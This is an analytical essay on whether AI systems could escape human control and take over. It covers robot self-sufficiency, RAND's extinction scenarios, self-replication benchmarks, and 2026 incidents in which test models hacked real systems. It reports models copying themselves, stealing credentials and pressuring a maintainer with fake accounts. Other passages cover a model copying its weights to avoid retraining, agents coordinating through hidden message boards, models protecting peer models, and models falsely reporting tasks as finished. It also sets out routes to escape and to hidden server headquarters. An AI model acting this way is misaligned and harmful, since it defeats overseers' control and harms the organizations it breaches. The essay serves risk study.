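The ten-year forecast is demanding. If companies made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about ten million after ten years, and a hundred million a little over three years after that. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on the work of tens of millions of people. So even if no robot wore out and each one replaced one person, doubling output every year would not quite be enough. For the forecast to come true, output would have to grow faster, each robot would have to do the work of several people, or industry would have to need far fewer workers than it does today.

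The two also disagree about tacit knowledge, the skills people have but have never written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable. She adds that AIs may become such good learners that they can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

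Whether automating chip factories is profitable depends on what limits chip production. Lee doubts that a factory would run much faster without its workers, so automating it might save little more than their salaries. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to expand production elsewhere. Lee agrees that more factories would be very profitable. But he says that if what's lacking is expertise that nobody can write down, robots that take over routine tasks won't supply it, and the factories have probably automated most of those tasks already.

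The profit motive also weakens further up the supply chain, because chipmaking relies on thousands of other products and nobody has much reason to train an AI specially for each one. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from one broad body of training data. Lee expects companies to prefer specialized machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person nearby to carry parts or fix breakdowns. This would make companies much more productive but leave AIs dependent on people.

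Lee's point about the last few percent is the strongest part of his case, because self-sufficiency requires AIs to do every essential job, including those not worth automating. His evidence about slow adoption is weaker. Starship's robots spread slowly partly because delivering lunch doesn't pay much, and companies have far more to gain from making AI chips.

Robots may not be the only way for an AI to do without people. Cotra can imagine superintelligent AIs directing laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological, self-copying machines. Lee thinks enough smart AIs would probably find something that works eventually, but that it might take decades. Engineers have built aircraft that outdo birds in some ways, but they still can't build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

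Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots companies make, and whether the software that controls them keeps improving. She also wants someone to map the whole AI industry, count the people it could not run without, and see how fast that number falls. Lee would look at the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easy they are to repair. Even clumsy ones would change his mind if they were cheap and reliable, since people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. But if robotics advanced quickly and hardly anyone bought humanoid robots, Lee would take that as a sign that people were still doing work that AIs could not easily replace. Cotra would still count specialized machines as progress if they were taking over more of the work.

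### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, the research organization RAND considered the different question of whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer writes that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove their hypothesis by examining nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate in detail. They did not count a collapse of civilization as extinction, and they did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

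They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive and might rebuild.

The result for pathogens was less reassuring. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, so an AI would also have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves. Scientific American describes the team as judging pathogens a plausible extinction threat. In the report's more cautious wording, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

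The climate case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable, but RAND concluded that mass-producing much stronger greenhouse gases could. According to The Sociable, RAND's report describes this as a true extinction threat but says it is unclear what part AI would play.

RAND says an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these ways:

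- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice what is happening
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The last requirement is similar to Cotra's self-sufficiency but less demanding, since an AI could finish killing people without being able to run forever. It matters because RAND expects that killing everyone would take further work after society began to collapse. In the pathogen scenario, the infrastructure that AI depends on today would almost certainly shut down before that work was finished.

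Critics of the study reply that RAND looked at the wrong stage. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might likewise gain control by showing that resistance was hopeless. It could later cause extinction by any method and over any length of time. The critics also object that RAND had no reason to assume a very capable AI would limit itself to three threats that people already know about.

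The reply about timing is convincing but incomplete. RAND's figures show how hard it is to kill everyone while people are free to hide and fight back, and people already ruled by an AI would be much less able to do either. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. An AI that avoided killing most people could still need a comparable force, or some other hold over governments that they could not escape.

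### How little industry an AI could live on

Byrnes, who expects human-level AI to run on a single consumer chip, thinks people greatly overestimate how much industry an AI would need. He imagines that everyone has died and one AI remains, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, running on a chip with a solar panel and controlling two robots. The AI can run another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and the robots can build more robots from scavenged parts. Solar panels last about thirty years, and Byrnes says GPUs can last for decades if kept cool and clean. Students have already built fingerless robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal.

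The AI would eventually have to make its own chips, but Byrnes argues that it could do so with a much simpler supply chain than ours. Competition has pushed chipmakers to lower their costs rather than simplify production. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet light to print a whole pattern at once, which is fast but requires very complicated machines. Electron-beam machines, which draw the pattern gradually, produce finer detail and are far easier to build, but they are much too slow to be profitable. An AI with no competitors could make up for the slow speed by running millions of them in square kilometers of warehouses.

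A reader who debated this with Byrnes guessed that AIs that took over before automating the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to recover, because they would have few easily accessible resources and very little computing power. The reader later replied that chips and robots would stop working within weeks or months without modern logistics, and that the power grid would fail within days. Byrnes answered that the AI in his scenario doesn't use the grid. Many home solar systems shut off when the grid does, but he thinks a competent engineer could get around this with car batteries and some wiring. The reader then accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chain, though only slowly and painfully.

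Worn-out chips might not stop such an AI. Suppose it collected 100 million GPUs and ran a million at a time. Even if each lasted only the five to seven years that AI Impacts gives, the supply would last at least 500 years, provided that unused chips did not decay in storage. A million copies of an AI as capable as von Neumann could use that time to learn how to build electron-beam machines.

But this works only if each copy fits on one chip or a few. A model that needs racks of chips, industrial cooling and a steady supply of electricity could not run on scavenged solar panels. The grid would fail within days, and such an AI would probably not survive that. The argument about chip supply therefore depends largely on Byrnes's prediction of a far more efficient kind of AI. It also assumes that nobody is left to interfere with the slow rebuilding. If many people survived, they could smash solar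 panels and robots much faster than the AI could replace them.

### Surviving, ruling and killing

Today's AIs clearly depend on people to survive, but it doesn't follow that a ruling AI would need anyone's consent. An AI that depended on people would also have a strong reason to keep them alive. People sometimes conclude from this dependence that no AI can take over until robots can do every job, but that conclusion also assumes that an AI needs people's consent and needs to kill them.

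*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* makes a similar distinction. Without robots, an AI could kill everyone and itself, or enslave people and rule them. Only an AI that wants to rule a world without humans needs machines that can run without them. In the essay's scenario, an AI gains power in one country through human puppets, builds up robots there, and only then attacks the rest of the world.

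Human rulers have always depended on people who did not choose them, such as the farmers who fed kings. Engineers can keep a power station running without approving of whoever is in charge, as long as they prefer going to work to the alternative, which might be losing a salary or going to prison. If all the engineers stopped work together, they could shut down an AI that had taken power, but they would also cut off their own families' electricity and water, and each would have to trust the others to join in while the AI read their messages.

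Byrnes cites Joseph Stalin as someone who became a dictator with only human intelligence. The reader who debated him replied that Stalin already held a powerful post as General Secretary, built alliances patiently, and took over a country whose economy other people were running. Stalin's career is good evidence that a ruler can control millions of workers while depending on them, but weaker evidence that an AI could take over starting from a rented server, because Stalin rose through an organization that had already given him authority.

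AI Impacts considers an AI that enslaves or persuades the skilled workers it needs, and argues that controlling so many people in so many countries would be much harder than winning over a selected few. How much harder depends on how many workers are essential. Cotra thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million or a thousand, because a few thousand people could be willing defectors or people the AI had coerced. She considers it plausible that millions of robots could one day do most of the work with only thousands of people helping. Lee doubts that the number could get so low, because people have to be physically present for jobs such as working at a mine in Chile or climbing telephone poles.

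Lee nevertheless thinks an AI could be capable of running a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. The AI would make all the important decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would carry them out. He hopes people would refuse to live this way, but overcoming their refusal would not require better robots. Cotra also finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work.

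In his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee concludes from the physical objection that people should stay firmly in control of the physical world and protect power plants and factories from hacking. This would make things much harder for an AI on a rented server, but it would do less against AIs that people had already put in charge of the factories.

If an AI gained control while it still needed human workers, they might win back power through strikes or sabotage. The AI would therefore have a reason to become self-sufficient quickly, and ruling would make this easier. AI Impacts expects people to notice if an AI starts practicing chip manufacture and grid repair. An AI that already ruled would not have to hide the practice, and could order its workers to train their robot replacements.

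## What tests and incidents show about current systems

Researchers can test some of the earlier steps in the argument for an AI takeover. They can ask a model to copy itself out of a protected computer, rent a server or persuade a stranger to send money, and count how often it succeeds. They can't test the last step, gaining technology or leverage that no government can resist, because it depends on how armies, markets and whole populations would react, which no laboratory can reproduce.

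Tests like these measure ability, because the researchers tell the model what to do. They reveal much less about whether a model would try the same things on its own. The best evidence on that comes from a series of accidents in 2026, when models under test got into real organizations' computers.

### The parts of replication

*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides autonomous replication into four abilities. To copy itself to new computers and keep running there without human help, an AI has to get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain money or computing power, install itself on the new machines, and stay there for a long time. The team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, wrote 86 tasks in 20 families to cover these abilities.

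AISI's *RepliBench* summary describes some of the test tasks. In one, the model must sign up for an account with a cloud computing company. In another, it must fake an identity document that passes the checks financial companies run on new customers. In a third, it must install a working copy of itself on a network of machines, and the researchers then check whether the copy can do the same. They ran everything in a sealed environment and simulated outside services where they could.

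Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none was a credible threat. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the AI company Anthropic, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of working, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which passes 50 percent when *p* is only about 7 percent. A 7 percent success rate may be enough for opening an account, since an AI could keep trying, but an AI stealing its weights from a company that watches for theft might get only one attempt.

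The models did well at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They all failed the identity check, and they had trouble setting up lasting copies and getting weights past more realistic defenses. Some failures had little to do with ability. AISI found models that refused to continue after noticing the simulation, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or reported finishing a task they had never started. The scores may therefore understate what a model determined to copy itself could do.

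According to AISI, a model that can't do these tasks probably can't replicate, but one that passed them all might still fail in the real world, where it would have to do them in sequence without anyone noticing.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models were above 60 percent by summer 2025. They were still best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing themselves and staying in place. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed at replicating under real conditions, and it had not seen any model try to do so spontaneously.

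### Copying from one machine to another

Two other studies tested copying from start to finish. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025), from Fudan University in Shanghai, tested 32 language models, each with software that let it run commands on a computer. The researchers told each model to copy itself onto a second machine and left it to work out how. A trial succeeded only if the copy ran separately from the original and answered queries.

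Each model had ten trials, and 11 of the 32 models could do it. Some of these had as few as 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Larger models generally succeeded more often. In the researchers' example, a model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in one trial, and a model with 123 billion succeeded in seven.

The researchers present this as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had rated the replication risk from their own, stronger models as minimal. But the Fudan team mostly chose models whose weights anyone can download, whereas OpenAI's models would first have to take their weights from OpenAI. The second machine was also a virtual one that the model could already reach and didn't have to pay for. The study is good evidence that even mid-sized models from 2024 could install a copy of themselves without great difficulty, but much weaker evidence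 that they could have escaped anyone's control.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, removed one of these shortcuts in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The models had to break into the second machine before copying anything to it. Each target ran a web application with one planted security flaw. The model had to find the flaw, use it to obtain login details, and set up a copy that answered queries. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, and the main results for the first target were as follows:

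| Model | Weights it copied | Successes, leaving out refusals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 4 of 40 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 (0%) | 3 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 46 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 77 of 124 |
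| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 11 of 59 |

The Claude and GPT models run only on computers their developers control, so they couldn't copy themselves and installed one of Alibaba's open Qwen models instead. Opus 4.6's 81 percent therefore measures its skill at breaking into an easy target and setting up software there. The figures leave out refusals, which makes sense for measuring ability, since an AI that wanted to copy itself wouldn't refuse. But the omission makes them a poor guide to how today's models behave, because GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

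The researchers also tested whether the copies could make more copies. In a single demonstration, they started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different flaw, without human intervention. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 percent on the first target to 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third.

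A population of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before someone shuts it down. If a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, each copy needs more than 1/*p* attempts, which is about five at a success rate of 19 percent and about seventeen at 6 percent. Seventeen attempts at 30 to 60 minutes each would take less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. On these numbers, the copies would have plenty of time to spread, provided they could find enough machines like those in the study.

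Machines like the test targets are probably rare. The targets had none of the defenses that companies normally use, such as intrusion detection, and they stored login details where real web applications seldom keep them. They also had powerful graphics chips, which few servers on the internet have. The researchers told the model which machine to attack, so they did not test whether it could find suitable servers. They think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle to replication in the real world.

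Outside experts made similar points in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the model had carried out a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too much hardware to copy itself this way, and he worries more about criminals using AI agents to speed up familiar attacks.

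The point about hardware is a good one for the largest models, but it applies less to Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one chip that anyone can rent for $1 to $2 an hour. But a model that small is less likely to manage the later steps of a takeover, so for now the models that could spread most easily are not the ones that would be most dangerous after spreading. If Byrnes is right that a superintelligence could run on a single gaming chip, this trade-off would disappear.

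### Agents inside AI companies

A leading model may have its best chance of escaping human control while its developer is using it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, concludes that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

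The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to a lot of non-public information, so METR knew far more than an outside tester would. In return, any company could have left the project without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. These compromises are more likely to have made the report too reassuring than too alarming. METR expected agents to be able to run substantially more robust deployments in the following months.

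METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its reviews in October and November cover only Anthropic. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. METR had much wider access for the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. That possibility bears on whether an AI could build a more capable successor, part of the third step of the takeover argument.

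### Models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems. Each incident occurred during a cybersecurity exercise in which testers had asked the model to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

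In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted some records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped once it realized they were real. It may have stopped by luck, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

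AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026, though nobody was harmed. It had deliberately left the internet connected and some safeguards off to find out what the models could do. According to AISI, agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unauthorized actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 that it made, or about one in five. AISI (2026) found that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code.

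On July 21, OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in which several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes.

One objection to the Palisade study doesn't apply to these incidents, because the models entered real systems where nobody had planted flaws for a test. Each run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a current model can work alone for a day or so and get into places where nobody meant it to go. But in those incidents the model did not escape to the computers it reached. A single copy did everything, and it ran where staff could still stop it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team there noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, up to three days after the behavior began, and contained the behavior within about an hour.

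The incidents are weaker evidence that the models were seeking power. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, of coordination between agents, or of attempts to evade oversight. Mythos 5 did look for money to get a phone number, which it needed to open an account. It tried to use other people's payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free workaround and stopped looking for money. This is instrumental convergence on a very small scale, far short of what Thorstad calls catastrophic goal pursuit, because the model sought only enough money for one phone number.

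Live Science mentions a December 2025 case in which researchers linked to Alibaba said an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects to calling such agents rogue because the word treats software as a person. The objection is partly right for Anthropic's incidents, since the testers had asked for a cyberattack and the models carried one out on the wrong targets. But Moody also describes a case that looks more like organization. Agents from OpenAI took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to help one another with their tasks, and some edited it under a name made to look like the administrator's. Like Anthropic's models, these agents were working on tasks that people had given them.

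It is harder to judge how much the mistaken setup was to blame. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September Anthropic had changed its view. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model attacked about as often as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

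In a simulated version of the repository incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this comparison because the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

The evidence that models will sometimes try to save themselves is better, but it comes from situations that researchers built for the purpose. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task found a plan to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere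 in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition. So models can behave this way when given a strong reason, but it is still unclear whether they would in ordinary use.

### How far the evidence reaches

Set against the five steps of the takeover argument, the evidence looks like this.

| Step | Under real conditions | In artificial settings only | Not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
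| Getting free of the developer | Models entered outside systems while staff could still stop them | Open models copied themselves to other machines | A leading model taking its own weights from a well-defended company |
| Getting money | One agent mined cryptocurrency without permission | Models handled payments and persuaded simulated people to give money | An AI paying its own running costs for months |
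| Getting more computing power | Nothing beyond the same mining agent's use of its machines | One model spread across four prepared machines | Copies multiplying against real defenses, or an escaped AI building a better successor |
| Recruiting people | A model used fake accounts to put pressure on a software maintainer | Models won over simulated donors | People working for an escaped AI over a long period |
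| Gaining decisive technology or leverage | Nothing | Nothing | The whole step |

Some of the gaps in the first three rows could close soon. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent of Palisade's runs, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 percent, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. Nobody has measured the step in the last row, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

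## Takeover by AIs that people have already given power

An AI that starts on a rented server has to find its own computers, money and helpers. Companies and governments have already given many of these resources to the AIs they use. On Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes how such AIs could defeat humanity, by which he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He assumes the AIs want to do this, for whatever reason, and asks only whether they could. He leaves aside whether they might do better by trading with people.

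In his main scenario, the company that first develops human-level AI runs hundreds of millions of copies, which do research and make money. AI is profitable, so other organizations use it too. AIs start to take part in high-level business decisions and to operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. A few cause trouble, but not enough to make people give up AI. The rest mostly behave well until there are so many of them, in so many important jobs, that they can overpower people by acting together. Because people make the copies, no AI has to escape and multiply, as one does in his other scenario, where people run only a few AIs.

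### How many AIs there could be

Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that can afford the training can afford to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation that trained the model could therefore run it for

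10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.

That is about 300 million years, enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber Google's employees by more than 1,000 to one and the US armed forces by more than 100 to one, and equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The number that could run simultaneously depends on how long the training took. Hardware that did 10³⁰ operations in 100 days could run almost 1.2 billion copies at once.

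Both inputs were forecasts made in 2022 about a model that might exist around 2036. Karnofsky based them on a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as one guide to how much computation AI would need. He assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, he would have gotten 30 million copies.

More recent figures give much smaller populations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that developers would have trained about ten models with more than 10²⁶ operations each by 2026. For the running cost, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, a token being a word or part of one. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens a second. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens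 for software tasks that take a person an hour, which is 28 to 280 tokens for each second of human work. At 300 billion operations per token, Karnofsky's sum comes out like this:

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that could work for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ (Karnofsky's forecast) | 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky's forecast) | 300 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ (the report's central estimate) | 30 million |
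| 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10¹² (GPT-5 at the pace of human thought) | 1.3 million |
| 10²⁶ | 8 × 10¹³ (GPT-5 at its most long-winded) | 40,000 |

The populations in the last two rows are smaller because the training run is 10,000 times smaller, even though running a copy takes less computation than Karnofsky assumed. According to Epoch AI, the computation that developers use to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would grow from 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ in a little under six years.

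A bigger training run doesn't always allow more copies, though, because the number depends on the ratio of training compute to the compute each copy uses. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training data, and running it takes about two per parameter for each token it writes. The compute used for training could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on, whatever the model's size. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same data, training and running it both take ten times as much compute, so the number of copies stays the same. Training on more data raises that number, while long reasoning lowers it because each copy writes more tokens to do the same work.

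Companies also have far more hardware than a single training run of this size needs. Epoch AI estimated that the chips OpenAI used for running models could support about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million. If each worker needed as much computation as a human brain, the same chips could support only about 100,000. The estimate applies only to tasks that AI could already do, and in 2025 many jobs included tasks that AI couldn't do.

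These populations are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 percent of its computing power. In thinking speed, that is equivalent to 50 million people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the same number when he asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027. Karnofsky's 300 million is still some way off, but tens of millions within a few years is a reasonable guess.

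### Why ordinary ability could be enough

Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to take over the Earth using only the internet. We would have reason to worry even if none of them were geniuses. AIs in our own institutions would be better placed than those people. For example, an AI that schedules an army's fuel deliveries could stop the army from moving without inventing a weapon.

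But an AI that stops the fuel by itself will probably achieve little before someone replaces it. Carlsmith suggests that whether an AI would take such a risk depends on how satisfied it is with its best alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how much it minds failing. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with even odds of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. For an AI deciding whether to join a revolt, the odds depend on how many others join, so millions of AIs could want power and still do nothing because none expects the rest to act.

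### What would help AIs act together

Copies of one model are the most likely partners in a takeover. If training gave one copy flawed goals, the others probably have the same flaw, and each copy can guess what the others will do by considering what it would do itself. Carlsmith points out that AIs could coordinate this way without sending messages. But copies might still be rivals if their goals are selfish.

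Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, tested whether copies of an AI model can find each other without arranging it. They gave groups of 2 to 128 copies the same quiz and gave each copy some of the answers, but forbade sharing them. Every copy could write on a wiki, but the wiki had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read another's notes only by guessing the exact title of the page. On average across five models, copies got a missing answer this way 17 percent of the time in pairs and 56 percent of the time in groups of 128.

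Much of this increase is chance, because a larger group leaves more pages to find. But in the largest groups, most models shared more than their behavior in pairs predicted, which the researchers attribute to copies responding to what others had written. More capable models did not generally share more, and Claude Opus 4.6 never did while the rule was in force. Copies shared less when the researchers mixed two models in one group, because the two models tended to choose different titles.

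The result suggests that separating copies may not stop them from working together, though cheating on a quiz is much less serious than a revolt. Tan and colleagues also mention that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a package repository as a message board and, over several days, organized a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This is better evidence of coordination than the quiz, but it doesn't show that the agents wanted power over people.

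A larger plot would require more trust among the AIs. One reader of Karnofsky's essay objects that whatever helps AIs trust each other would also help people catch them. If AIs plot by email, a person can pose as an AI and ask about the plan, and a company can read the mailboxes. This objection is good against plots that involve a lot of communication, but weaker against copies that can predict each other.

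A takeover is harder if it needs help from rival developers' AIs. Suppose it required AIs from five developers, each with a 20 percent chance of being misaligned. If those chances were independent, all five would be misaligned about one time in 3,000. If misalignment depended entirely on a single flaw in a training method that every developer used, all five would be misaligned one time in five.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because different developers' models are quite similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Possible reasons include overlapping training data and similar training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. Models that make similar mistakes don't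 necessarily have similar goals, but a model checking another's work may miss errors it would have made itself.

An AI might also protect another AI without sharing its goals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model it tested, including models from rival developers, sometimes misbehaved to protect another model. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be averse to harming other agents, or may feel something like "AI solidarity". An AI guard with this tendency might fail to report a rogue AI even if the guard had no interest in a takeover.

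### Rival AIs as a check

If many companies and governments have capable AIs, perhaps they would stop any one group that tried to take over. Karnofsky thinks this is a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new weapons, but not to a revolt in which AIs everywhere side with each other against people. In that case, what matters is the balance of power between all the AIs and all the people, and more AIs make that balance worse for people.

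His answer assumes that the AIs would coordinate, but the objection is that they wouldn't. Companies want their AIs to follow company orders and would use other AIs to make sure they do. So the objection is fairly strong if developers train their models in different ways, and weak if most of the world's AIs are copies of a few similar models. Computing power is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had around 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google and Meta owned about a third.

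Carlsmith suggests using AIs without long-term goals as some of the guards, along with ordinary software that people can verify. An AI with only short-term goals has little to gain from a takeover, and it could still look for security holes in code or judge whether an action is suspicious, because these tasks don't take much long-range planning. Such guards might fail against a superintelligent AI, but they should do better against the roughly human-level AIs in Karnofsky's scenario.

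### Warning signs

People might notice early misbehavior and respond before a revolt could succeed. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough. In civil wars and revolutions, people often go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. A reader replies that civil wars divide people, whereas almost everyone would lose from an AI takeover and so have reason to resist it. This difference is important, but countries have often failed to cooperate on problems that threaten all of them.

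The break-ins of 2026 led to a response of this kind, and Anthropic's newer models behaved better when the company simulated one of the incidents. This is encouraging about AIs that misbehave early and often, but much less so about AIs that behave well until they can take over, because developers can't correct failures they never see.

Responding also gets harder as people come to depend on AI. A company can easily withdraw an AI that drafts its emails. But if AIs ran hospitals, power grids and air defenses, withdrawing them could kill people, and officials would probably demand much stronger evidence before doing it.

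### Switching off the servers

Karnofsky takes seriously the objection that people could cut the power to the computers AIs run on. People who recognized a revolt could attack or shut down the few areas that held most of the servers. The AIs in his scenario therefore need a "headquarters", property where they can run servers safely. Human allies might buy it for them, or AIs inside a company might pretend to work normally while using its servers for themselves. AIs that already operated military equipment might defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

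The headquarters might not have to be very large. Epoch AI estimates that about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could run 7 million digital workers, or roughly 15 per chip, so 100,000 workers would need about 7,000 chips. OpenAI's chips, equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 7,000 chips would use about 8 megawatts, as much as about 6,000 American homes. A front company could plausibly run a data center of that size. But at the low end of Epoch AI's range, the same workforce would need 120,000 chips and more than 130 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide.

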